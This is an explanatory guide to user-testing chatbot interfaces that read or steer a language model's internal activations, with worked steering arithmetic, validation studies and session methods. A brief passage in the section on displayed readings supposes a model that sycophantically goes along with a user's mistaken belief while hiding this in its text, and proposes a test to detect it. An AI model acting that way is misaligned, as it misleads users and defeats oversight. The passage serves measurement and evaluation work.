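# User testing of AI control interfaces: how to judge whether a design helps people understand the system

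## What these interfaces show and control, and the two kinds of user test

People normally use a chatbot by typing text and reading its replies. Over the past few years, researchers have built interfaces that also give users access to the inside of the language model, the AI system that writes those replies. Some of these interfaces display a measurement from inside the model while it works. Others have a slider or switch that changes the model's internal state, and with it the replies. User tests of these interfaces draw on usability testing, an older practice of watching people use a product and recording where they succeed, struggle or complain. These interfaces are harder to test because a person can find one easy to use and still be wrong about what it does.

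In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) built a slider that sits under the chat and runs from "budget" at −100 to "luxury" at 100. If a person asking for gift ideas drags it to the right, the chatbot's next suggestions cost more. Fourteen people tried the slider, two other designs and a plain chatbot. They rated how likely they were to use each one again, how satisfied and how much in control they felt, and how well they expected it to remember their preferences.

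Those ratings would not show whether the woman understands the slider. She may believe that it hides products above a certain price, or that it adds the word "luxury" to her question without telling her, and either belief fits what she has seen. One participant complained that the chatbot and the user might understand a preference differently, so the number on the slider meant little. Participants also stated their preferences beforehand, but only 86% then set the slider on the matching side, even though they were choosing for themselves. The others may have misread the control, or they may have wanted something different for that particular task. Nobody asked them what they expected the slider to do, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

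### Behind the slider

A language model splits text into pieces roughly the size of words and passes each piece through a stack of layers. At every layer, each piece has a long list of numbers called activations, which the model computes from the output of the layer below. The model computes new activations for each text.

Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in these lists, though the idea has its critics. A direction specifies how much each number changes relative to the others, such as raising the second number twice as much as the first and lowering the third. A feature is a direction or component in the activations that someone has given a readable label, such as "luxury" or "formality".

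One way to find a direction is by contrast. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, instructed a model to behave empathetically and then to do the opposite, averaged the activations in each case and subtracted one average from the other. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to distinguish two kinds of text using only the activations. Its learned weights form the direction. Bo and colleagues found their luxury direction this way. *Neural Transparency* describes probes as the more demanding method, because they need training and a lot of data, but Bo and colleagues managed with 50 to 80 example answers for each side of a preference.

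Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a concept that a researcher has picked. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a very large set of components, using only a few at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat it as a set of probes whose labels nobody knows yet. The labels come afterwards, often from another language model. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, collected passages that activated each component and asked Claude what they had in common.

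A label made this way describes what activates a feature, but a user moving the slider cares about how the feature changes the output. The two don't always match. While building a chat interface for the company Goodfire, McGrath and colleagues found that some features changed the output reliably while others that looked very similar did little or nothing.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, so that its output shifts in a chosen direction. The basic operation is one addition:

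new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Suppose a layer held three numbers for each piece of text instead of thousands. The old activation is (4.0, 1.0, −1.5) and the luxury direction is (0.1, 0.2, −0.2). At a steering strength of 20, the software multiplies the direction by 20, which gives (2.0, 4.0, −4.0), and adds the result to the old activation to get (6.0, 5.0, −5.5). At a strength of −20, the new activation would be (2.0, −3.0, 2.5), a push toward "budget". The remaining layers process the new activation as if the model had produced it itself.

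Bo and colleagues apply the push at 32 layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google. Their slider runs from −100 to 100 because people find that scale easy to read, but the actual strength runs only from about −30 to 30, since the text deteriorates outside that range. If the mapping is linear, setting the slider to 67 gives a strength of about 20.

Interfaces built on sparse autoencoders often work slightly differently. Jørgensen and Hansen set the chosen feature to a fixed value, whatever its value was before. This is equivalent to the same addition with a varying strength, equal to the set value minus the current one. If the setting is 10, the strength is 7 when the feature is at 3 and zero when it is already at 10. Two sliders that look identical on screen can therefore behave differently, and someone who has learned one may mispredict the other.

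A direction can also serve for measuring. To get a reading, the software multiplies the activation and the direction number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the squared length of the direction:

reading = (activation · direction) / ‖direction‖²

For the activation before steering, the products sum to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the squared length is 0.09, so the reading is 0.9 / 0.09 = 10. After steering by 20, the same calculation gives 30, because adding 20 times a direction always raises the reading along that direction by exactly 20.

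### Readings, controls, or both

The interface in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) shows readings but has no controls, so users can change the readings only by writing something different. A circular chart beside the chat shows six traits, each paired with its opposite, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The software takes the readings at the end of the user's message, so the chart can change before the reply appears.

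The numbers on such a chart are easy to misread. Karny and colleagues simulated many conversations, noted the highest and lowest values for each trait, and rescaled the readings to fit between them. "Toxicity 20%" therefore means roughly a fifth of the way to the extreme in those simulations. A person with no training in how AI models work could wrongly take it to mean that one reply in five will be toxic, or that the next reply has a 20% chance of being toxic.

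The budget–luxury slider is the reverse case, a control with no reading of the model. The number beside it is the user's setting, and nothing on the screen shows what the model has done with it.

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform aimed mainly at researchers, lets visitors search tens of millions of features and similar directions, see the passages that most activate one of them, and then use it to steer a model. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes TalkTuner, a Harvard prototype that combines display and control for ordinary users. It shows them the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender and income, with sliders to change those estimates.

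Having both on one screen ought to help, since a person can move a control and watch the effect. But by the arithmetic above, if the software takes the reading along the same direction as the push, and at the same layer, the reading will go up whenever the slider does, even if the replies stay the same. A user who watches the reading will conclude that the control works, when she can only tell that from the replies.

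### Two purposes for a test

Designers run a formative test with users while they are still designing the slider, to find out what to change. They run a summative test on the finished design, to judge it against a stated standard or an alternative such as plain chat.

The terms "formative" and "summative" come from Michael Scriven, a founder of evaluation as an academic discipline, who was writing about school curricula. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) traces them to his 1967 dispute with Lee Cronbach. Cronbach thought evaluation does more good while a course can still be changed than once it is finished. Scriven thought both kinds were worth doing, and described the formative one as "outcome evaluation of an intermediate stage in the development of the teaching instrument". Robert Stake later made the well-known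 comparison of formative evaluation to the cook tasting the soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it.

Scriven later objected to people treating his terms "formative" and "summative" as names for two kinds of test, because the same test can serve either purpose. Suppose a researcher asks ten people what the slider will do at −50. If she reads the wrong answers, finds that four people expected a price filter and rewrites the label, the test is formative. If she counts the right answers and compares the total with a pass mark set in advance, it is summative. A team may do both with one product. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, from the IASDR 2025 design conference, reports both for a feature-steering interface for lay users.

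He also rejected the idea that formative work can be sloppier, which is in some tension with usability testing practice. In *Human Factors*, which covers medical devices, the trade publication The Silver Sheet describes formative tests as lightweight early studies and summative tests as a form of device validation, usually with a different number of participants. Both positions seem partly right. A formative round can be small because its purpose is to find problems, but its questions still have to be good, since a question that misses people's real confusion will misdirect the redesign.

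### Why usability is not enough

Interactive products are usually judged by their usability. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, confirmed by ISO in 2023), part 11 of the international standard ISO 9241, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals, in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money or materials they use to do so. Satisfaction is how far their physical, emotional and cognitive responses to using the product meet their needs and expectations. Usability in this sense depends on the users, goals and context, so a good result with engineers doesn't show that lay users will do well.

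The woman with the slider finds a gift she likes in four minutes and enjoys herself. The interface has done well on all three counts, but she may still believe that the slider is a price filter.

The classic case of this kind is the household thermostat. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in depth and found two ideas of how the dial works. On the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. On the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. The valve theory conflicts with the engineering of these systems, but Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held it, and it served them well enough day to day. A British follow-up, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate ideas of home heating.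 The valve theory misleads someone who comes home to a cold house, wants 20 degrees, and sets the dial to 28 to get there sooner. With a simple on-off furnace, the room takes just as long to reach 20 degrees and then overheats.

The ISO definition allows testers to measure understanding but does not require it. The tester specifies the goals, and "knows what the slider will do" could be one of them. The standard also has a term for a related problem, the use error, which covers an action whose result differs from what the user expected, and it notes that users may not realize they have made one. But testers who choose the obvious goal, such as a gift list the user likes, will never measure understanding.

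The user who believes in the price filter has a wrong mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines a mental model in this context as the user's understanding of the AI system, and distinguishes it from a user model, the computer's picture of the person. TalkTuner displays a user model, but whether people understand the display depends on their mental models. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps someone interpret a system, predict it, simulate it in her head and know its limits.

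Prediction is the easiest of these to check, and this reference tests it throughout by asking whether a person can say in advance what the system will do. She does not need to know anything about activations to pass. Karny and colleagues distinguish functional mental models, which cover how a system behaves on the surface, from structural ones, which match its inner workings. A functional model is enough for this test.

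People with a false theory can also pass the test if the questions are easy. Someone with the valve theory correctly predicts that turning up the dial will warm the room. A useful question is about a case where the false theory predicts something different from what the system does, and Bo and colleagues' sample replies contain one. They asked the steered model for camping supplies. At a strength of 20, it recommended a safari-style tent and used grander prose, including the phrase "comfort and convenience". At −20, the sample reply listed ordinary types of tent and didn't mention price. A woman who thinks the slider filters by price would expect cheap tents at one end, expensive tents at the other, and the same plain sentences at both.

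## Checking the controls before testing people

People can't learn what a slider does if it does something different each time. When people in a user test predict a control's effects badly, the design may be confusing or the control may be erratic, and you can't tell which from their answers. It makes sense to test the control first, without users.

A control can fail in three ways. The direction the developers found in the model's activations may not match the control's label. Pushing the activations along that direction may not produce the labelled behaviour. A control that works in general may still have settings that have no visible effect or ruin the text. Developers need to check for all three, since a good result on one check doesn't guarantee the others.

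### From the label to the activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues checked their readings against prompts of known strength. They had the AI model Claude write system prompts, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character, at levels 1 to 5 of each trait. They computed the reading for each prompt and fitted a straight line relating the readings to the requested levels. The line's R² is the share of the variation in the readings that the requested level accounts for, from 0 for no straight-line relation to 1 for a perfect fit.

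For empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, R² was between 0.73 and 0.90. For sycophancy and encouragement it was 0.56 to 0.57, and for hallucination it was only 0.34, so the requested level accounted for about a third of the variation in the hallucination reading. Karny and colleagues suspect that hallucination is hard to elicit on demand, which seems right, since "hallucinate at level 3" is an odd instruction. But their chart drew hallucination like the other traits, so users couldn't know to trust it less.

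Shorter prompts also gave more extreme readings than longer ones with equivalent content, and the readings were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. The labels didn't cover either effect. The experiment required prompts to have at least 100 characters and proper grammar. In a product without that rule, a user who shortened a prompt might see the chart jump even though the request was the same.

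The 2026 follow-up by Karny and colleagues used a larger model, ten levels and a hundred prompts per trait. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, which did not include hallucination. Toxicity and sycophancy did poorly at first, but improved when the researchers generated five times as many example replies and used a stronger AI judge to sort them. Both studies chose the layer with the best R² and reported R² on the same prompts, so the figures are probably slightly too high. Reporting R² on new prompts would have avoided this problem.

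All of this assumes that the prompts Claude writes match their intended levels. To check, three people (one author and two other researchers) rated 60 of the 600 prompts on the same ten-point scale. Their ratings differed from the intended level by 0.99 points on average (95% interval 0.78 to 1.21). That is good agreement, but they rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies. A chatbot told to be 8 out of 10 for empathy may write replies that readers would rate 5, and this check can't detect that. The same three people could have tested for this by rating 60 replies instead.

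The writing tool in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds directions in a model's activations before labeling them. For each writing task, it generates 30 drafts and finds up to three directions along which the drafts' activations vary most. A second language model then compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the difference. The sliders might be "Formality" and "Urgency" for a workplace message and "Vividness" for a story. In an earlier evaluation of this discovery method, people read the model's own text, and in 75.6% of ratings they judged the texts at the two ends accurate to their labels.

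So roughly one rating in four went against the label. A writer also can't tell from the average whether her "Dissonance" slider is one of the good ones, because the system makes new sliders for every task. Developers of such a tool can only check a sample.

### From the activations to behaviour

Features from sparse autoencoders usually get their labels from the passages that activate them. To check a label, researchers typically steer only that feature, at one typical strength, and see whether the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried several strengths instead. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". They steered it while asking the model questions such as whether it was sentient, and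 counted the replies that contained a disclaimer. They also steered a feature labeled "humans creating art" and counted the replies that used philosophical vocabulary.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": replies with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

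The second feature would make a reasonable slider, although "philosophical" would be a better label for it. The first would make a terrible slider, because users would expect moving it to the right to produce more disclaimers, but moving it in either direction would produce fewer. At +500 the model often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label described when the feature was active, which was a poor predictor of what steering it did.

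Most of the contemplative replies at +500 were repetitive, which could be a sign that the model was breaking down. That explanation is less likely for a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share using a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as normal. It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent one, partly because the text had already deteriorated at the strengths where the style changed.

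Researchers usually find features by looking for ones that are active when the model behaves in some way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations generally can't establish what an intervention will do, because steering moves the activations in ways that ordinary text never does. For example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but across four models, predictions from correlations got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases where switching a feature off had any effect.

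Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, were correct in 91% to 97% of cases. Gradients take little compute, so a developer can use them to rule out weak candidates early. However, they are most reliable for small changes, and sliders often make large ones.

The effect can also depend on the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for possible next words. Few features pushed those scores in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, though usually along several directions. Features involved in operations like copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects,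 presumably because the right output depends on the word being copied. A slider for such a feature can be useless even if the feature is important to how the model works.

These three studies are about sparse autoencoders. A mismatch between label and effect is probably less likely for directions found by contrast or with a probe, like the one behind the budget–luxury slider, because they come from text that already shows the behaviour. Developers still have to check them on a range of prompts.

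### From the slider to visible output

The usable range of a control is the span of steering strengths over which it has a visible effect and the text stays good. Bo and colleagues looked for this range in five small open models, using 30 real questions about things like travel, food and gifts. They estimated how luxurious a reply was by comparing it with Yelp reviews of expensive and cheap places:

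effect = similarity to reviews of expensive places − similarity to reviews of cheap places

They also needed a penalty for bad text. For this they used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, which tends to rise as text falls apart. The adjusted score at strength d is:

adjusted effect = (effect at d − effect at 0) / (perplexity at d / perplexity at 0)

If a push raises the effect by 0.10 and leaves perplexity alone, the score is 0.10. If perplexity doubles, the score is 0.05.

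The usable range of steering strengths was about −10 to 10 for StableLM 2 1.6B and Qwen2.5-7B, and about −30 to 30 for Mistral-7B and the two Gemma models. Qwen and Mistral are the same size, yet Mistral's range was three times as wide, so a developer who swaps the model behind a slider has to find the range again. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the activations they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so a strength of 10 is a large push in Llama and a negligible one in Qwen. Mallavarapu and Gu avoid part of this problem by scaling each push to the length of the activation, with sliders running from −1.5 to 1.5.

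Bo and colleagues call their ranges approximate. Their main tests stopped at 30, so three of the models may tolerate higher values. They also cut replies off at 100 tokens (well under 100 words), and longer replies have more chances to go wrong.

Automatic checks for bad text, which usually look for loops and very short replies, can miss a lot. At a strength of +500 on the disclaimer feature, such a check flagged none of the 96 replies, but only 12 had reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that a check related to perplexity (how likely the text is under the unsteered model) can also pass repetitive text. Someone should read a sample of replies at every setting users can reach.

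The middle of the slider needs checking too. Users will probably take 0 to be neutral, but it only means that no steering is applied. Bo and colleagues found that, without steering, their models already leaned towards touristy over hipster suggestions and towards adults over kids. What the user types also affects the replies. With the slider well towards budget, a request for luxury camping supplies still produced a list ranging from simple pop-up tents to backpacking tents. In the live conversations of their user study, the correlation between the slider setting and the preference expressed in the replies was only 0.54.

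### Side effects

A side effect is a change in the output that the control's label does not mention. For example, the luxury slider also makes the prose grander. Writers using DimSteer noticed side effects too, giving a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 when asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described.

Developers can partly forecast side effects before steering anything. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output the same way in different contexts, or more exactly the average of

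|cos(effect in this context, average effect)|

where 1 means that the effect always lies along the same line. Collateral spread is how many other features move when this one does, relative to the size of the effect. Duan then tried to predict both from facts available in advance, such as how crowded the feature's direction is by similar ones and which words it directly favours.

The rank correlations between predicted and measured values were mostly between about 0.4 and 0.6 on the main measures, which is sometimes enough to build a better shortlist. In GPT-2-small, features that Duan predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and had lower collateral spread. In Llama-3.1-8B the forecast helped only with collateral spread (0.21 against 0.28), and in Pythia-70M only with stability. In Gemma-2-2B the improvement in collateral spread was very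 small. The best predictor differed from model to model. Duan counted changes in other features inside the model, so a feature with a good score might still change the text in ways that readers notice.

Sliders can also interact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features one at a time, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three together at the same setting, 4 of 12 recipes were filled with meaningless codes instead of content. Suppressing three features makes a larger total change than suppressing one, so they also tested 50 random directions of matching size. Only 2 of 400 recipes failed in the same way, which shows that the particular combination of features mattered as well as the total size of the change.

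Bo and colleagues found a milder effect when they steered two preferences together, with steering only slightly weaker at the extremes. An interface with several sliders therefore needs tests of slider combinations, especially with several sliders near their ends. Random directions are a useful comparison for single sliders too. Steering along them reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, so some of a slider's apparent effect may be what any push of that size would cause.

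### Building the answer key

Once the control works tolerably well, the developer can record what it does. The system's measured behaviour becomes the answer key for scoring users' predictions. The developer needs this key before the user test, and needs a new one after any change to the model, the direction or the randomness setting, because each key applies to only one version of the system.

The developer starts by choosing prompts and settings. The prompts should resemble what users will type and include a few that the control might handle badly. The settings should include 0, both ends of the range and some points between. The system generates many outputs for each combination, because a language model gives different replies to the same prompt. A designer trying out a slider sees only one reply per setting, which is far too few.

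People then rate the outputs without knowing which setting produced them. A good method is to show each steered reply beside an unsteered reply to the same prompt, in random order, and ask which one suggests more expensive things. An open question about other differences will reveal side effects. The raters shouldn't be the designers, who know what they hope to see, and at least two people should rate each pair so that disagreements show up. An AI judge can rate more outputs once its ratings have been checked against the human ones. Karny and colleagues had to replace their AI judge partly because it misjudged replies on subtler traits.

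If 14 of 20 replies at some slider setting shift as labeled, the success rate is 70%, but the 95% interval is about 46% to 88%. If raters are choosing between two replies, a slider that does nothing will score about 50%, which is inside that interval, so this result can't rule out a slider with no effect. With 70 of 100 replies, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. The slider then clearly does something, though it fails often enough that users should know.

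The interval also applies only to the prompt that produced the replies. Twenty replies about camping tents are weak evidence of how the slider affects replies about Mother's Day gifts. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen accounted for their 96 replies coming from just eight prompts, the interval around their 87.5% disclaimer rate widened from 79–93% to 77–97%. If the developer wants to make a claim about the slider in general, it is usually better to spread a fixed number of replies over more prompts than to collect more replies to each one, but a test item about one particular prompt needs plenty of replies to that prompt.

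Part of a key for the luxury slider might look like this, with invented counts:

| Prompt | Slider | Expected change from 0 | Replies that changed this way | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift for a mother | +67 | More expensive gifts | 19 of 20 | 75–100% | Keep |
| Camping supplies | +67 | Grander wording | 18 of 20 | 68–99% | Keep, as a side effect |
| Camping supplies | −67 | Cheaper tents | 14 of 20 | 46–88% | Mark as unstable |

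The developer should set the rule for unstable items before anyone sees users' answers. A simple rule is to keep an item only if the whole interval lies above 50%, which takes at least 15 out of 20 replies. The developer can drop the other items or keep them with "it varies" as the correct answer. Keeping them is often more useful, since knowing where a control is unreliable is part of understanding it. Either way, the write-up should report the number of unstable items. If half the items fail, a test on the other half will make the interface look much easier to understand than it is.

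Testing ten prompts at five settings, with 20 replies for each combination, produces 1,000 replies. If three people judge every reply and each judgment takes 20 seconds, the rating takes only about 17 hours in total.

### Why the displayed reading can't be the key

When an interface has a display, it is easy to score users against the numbers it already computes, as Karny and colleagues did in both of their studies. In the first, they reported that participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, but strictly this means that the participants disagreed with the display. If the display is wrong, as it may often be for hallucination, a user who disagrees with it may be right.

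The shortcut also favours the display. People who can see the chart have a version of the answers in front of them, so they will score better than people who can't, even if the chart has nothing to do with how the chatbot behaves. Karny and colleagues reply that their participants had to judge a whole conversation and couldn't just copy a number. That makes copying harder, but someone who averages the chart's numbers in their head will still do well.

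One participant in the follow-up, P224, asked a chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration, mostly ignored the chart, and judged the replies by reading them. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The chart's empathy reading was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so P224 ended up among the worst scorers. But Karny and colleagues describe the replies as supportive on the surface. If independent readers had also found them empathetic, P224 would have been right about the chatbot's behaviour and the chart would have been wrong.

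The argument for using activations is that a model's text may not reveal its tendencies. A model might decide to go along with a user's mistaken belief and write a reply that doesn't look sycophantic. This is a fair worry, and a rating of one reply may well miss the problem. But a hidden tendency that matters should show up somewhere in behaviour. To test for sycophancy, a developer can ask the same factual question many times while the simulated user states opposite opinions, and count how often the answer follows the opinion. If the activation reading predicts that count, that is a good reason to display it. Agreement between the reading and the level of sycophancy written into a system prompt is much weaker evidence.

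For sliders the shortcut is worse still, because steering along a direction raises the reading along it automatically, whatever happens to the replies.

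## Running formative tests

Once the team has a working control and an answer key, it can begin formative testing. In each session, a tester sits with one person, sets a few tasks, and notes where the person gets stuck or draws a wrong conclusion. After several sessions, the team changes the design and tests it with new people.

### Choosing a question, a prototype and participants

Each round needs a question whose answer could change the design. "Do people think the slider hides products above a certain price?" is a good one, because if several people think so, the team can reword the label or show sample sentences from both ends of the slider. "Is the slider intuitive?" is too vague, because hardly any result would tell the team what to do next.

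Earlier user research can supply the questions for a formative test. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes two phases of user research for a lay interface. The designers thought existing tools overwhelmed people by letting them type any prompt and steer any of a huge number of features. Their user testing suggested that steering was most valuable to lay people for creating personas, versions of the model with a character for a particular use, such as a patient maths tutor. They designed the interface around personas and then tested how to represent features on the screen, how to help people build an intuition for steering, and how to help people who face an empty screen and don't know what to try. The resulting interface has simpler controls and shows responses for comparison.

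The abstract gives no participant numbers and no separate results for the three kinds of decision. Another team can borrow the questions but should check the persona finding with its own users. The interface ran Llama 3.1 8B through an API from Goodfire. In 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* had also recommended steering for personas, though to developers who serve many customer groups in different styles. Goodfire has deprecated its demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on the same post, so anyone who wants to repeat the tests will probably have to rebuild the interface on other software.

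The next choice is between a live model and outputs generated in advance. With a live model, people can type whatever they like and see what the system does, but they have to wait. In Mallavarapu and Gu's study of DimSteer, the writing tool with automatically discovered sliders, a new draft took an average of 14.9 seconds after a slider change. The 16 participants typically made four or five changes in a task of a little over three minutes, so they may have spent about a third of that time waiting. This delay probably makes people try fewer settings and make bigger changes. It also gives them time to forget the previous draft, so they notice less of what changed.

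Stored outputs remove the wait and make sessions easier to compare, because everyone sees the same texts. But people can use only the prompts the team prepared, and they'll find the slider more pleasant than it will be in the product. Storing only one reply per setting is a worse problem, because it makes the slider look perfectly consistent. A live system can have the same problem. DimSteer saved each draft and restored it when the participant returned to the same setting, which saved time but hid how much drafts vary by chance.

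A reasonable fix is to store about ten replies for each setting, show one at random each time, and add the delay the real system will have. The team already has suitable replies from building the answer key, but it should keep some prompts out of the prototype for later tests.

Mixing live and stored text can also work. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested a chat interface for science questions with a slider from 1 (simplest language) to 5 (most complex). Moving the slider switched between versions written to different instructions and did not steer activations. Before each session, the researchers generated a report on a topic the participant had picked. During the session, a fast model used the report to write all five versions of an answer at once. Participants could ask their own questions, and they didn't have to wait for new text each time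 they moved the slider.

The participants should resemble the eventual users. A lay interface should therefore not be tested on people who work on language models, whom the team can screen out by asking applicants what they do and how they think a chatbot works. Published studies mostly fall short here. Panigrahi and August's 16 participants were mostly academics with science or engineering backgrounds. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had 19 participants, of whom 16 were students or researchers. All 16 of DimSteer's participants had experience of writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing every day. A design that confuses people like these will probably confuse lay users too, but lay users may also struggle with designs that these people find easy. The number of participants a round needs depends on how common the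 problems are.

### The session

Before participants touch a control, the tester can ask what they think it will do. Mallavarapu and Gu similarly had participants read a draft and state in a sentence or two what they wanted to change before seeing the sliders. Afterwards, participants said whether the sliders matched, refined or differed from that plan. Without the earlier statement, someone who sees a slider called "Directness" can easily believe they wanted directness all along.

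Some tools need a practice stage. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEfarer, which has no steering control but displays the features of a model that sorts texts into categories. The five participants, all PhD students working on interpretability or explainability, first had a tutorial and then used the tool to answer questions about an example model. This let the researchers check that participants could operate the tool and read its charts. Each participant then had 30 minutes to explore a different model, which sorted news articles by topic.

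After practice like this, people are less likely to misread a chart and so draw a wrong conclusion about the news model. But practice can also teach people the thing the round is supposed to test. For the luxury slider, the tester could show people how to move and reset it without giving any example of its effect on the replies.

The main part of the session has three tasks. The tester should start with open exploration, such as "Find a present for someone you know, using anything on the screen". This shows whether people notice the slider, what they try first and what they ignore. A more specific task would hint at what to notice or try.

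In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used the opposite order to test a tool that helps researchers find features in a language model. Twelve computer science students had 20 minutes of training, then 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then 20 minutes to explore a subject of their choice. Training people first makes sense for a tool with six linked panels, where an untrained person might make no progress, but the test then can't show how a newcomer would begin.

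The target task asks people to reach a particular result, such as gift suggestions that cost about twice as much. It shows whether they can use the control, but success doesn't show that they understand it. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine-learning practitioners worked with an image model that made two kinds of mistake. It sometimes relied on words written on a picture instead of what the picture showed, and it gave women lower-status job labels than men. Participants first looked at which features had contributed to each mistake, and then got sliders to weaken or strengthen those features. All eight corrected both kinds of mistake, but one fixed the first kind on the fourth attempt without having recognized the problem or identified the feature responsible.

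In the explanation task, the tester asks people to describe what the slider does, as if to a friend who will use it tomorrow. Only one of Labarta and colleagues' eight participants understood that the slider multiplied a feature's activation, so that −1 removed it and +1 doubled it. Four thought the slider changed the model's weights, the permanent numbers it learned in training. Another thought it finetuned the model, or trained it further. Seven of the eight had never used steering before, but all of them worked in machine learning, so lay users are unlikely to do better.

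Some of these wrong ideas matter because they lead to wrong predictions. Someone who thinks the slider changes the model's weights may expect its effect to last, but steering affects only the replies generated while the setting is on. The tester can check this by asking, "If you put the slider back to 0 and start a new chat tomorrow, will today's setting still make a difference?" Asking about a specific case also helps when an explanation is vague. Someone who says that the luxury slider "makes it fancier" may mean the products, the prose or both, and the tester can find out by asking what will happen to a request for camping supplies.

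People think aloud throughout the tasks, saying what is going through their minds. Panigrahi and August's instructions are a good model. They told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, that nobody was testing them, and that they should say so if they felt confused, frustrated or surprised. They also asked participants to keep describing what they were doing, why, and what they expected to happen.

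Asking people to predict what a control will do is especially useful for these interfaces. When someone moves a slider on a live system, the tester has perhaps 15 seconds before the new reply appears, which is enough to ask, "What do you think will change?" A prediction made before the reply is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, because people can make almost any reply fit a slider's label. The question also makes people watch the slider more closely than they would at home, so the tester could leave it out of the open exploration and use it in the other tasks.

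The tester also has to avoid explaining the interface. If a participant asks, "Does this change the price?", a good reply is "What makes you think it might?" Someone other than the designer should run the session, because people tend to be kind about a design in front of the person who made it. In the interview afterwards, the tester should ask for details that a polite person can't easily invent. For example, Panigrahi and August asked participants whether they could tell the five levels apart and, if so, how.

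### What to listen for

Participants often take a label to mean something the designers did not intend. Someone who sets the luxury slider to 40 might say, "So that's about forty dollars". In Labarta and colleagues' study, four of the eight participants found the text descriptions of features confusing, while seven valued the example images. Text interfaces can use examples too. DimSteer previews the text at either end of each slider, which helps users tell apart labels as similar as "Vivid" and "Sensational", two of the three sliders for a description of a night market.

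A person who seems to understand a label may still misunderstand it. One DimSteer participant wanted a work message to have "more seriousness" and recognized the "Formality" slider as what they had meant. But a message can have either quality without the other. The tester should ask such a participant what the slider would do to a cheerful message.

Testers should also listen for participants who attribute a random change to the slider. For example, a participant might move the luxury slider from 20 to 30, see the reply change from scarves to candles, and conclude that candles are more luxurious, even though the model might have switched to candles anyway. The tester can check the claim against the replies in the answer key, or generate a new reply without moving the slider and ask what changed and why. If the participant attributes the difference to the slider's position, they haven't understood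 how much replies vary. At the end, the tester should explain that the slider didn't move for the new reply, so that participants don't leave with a false idea.

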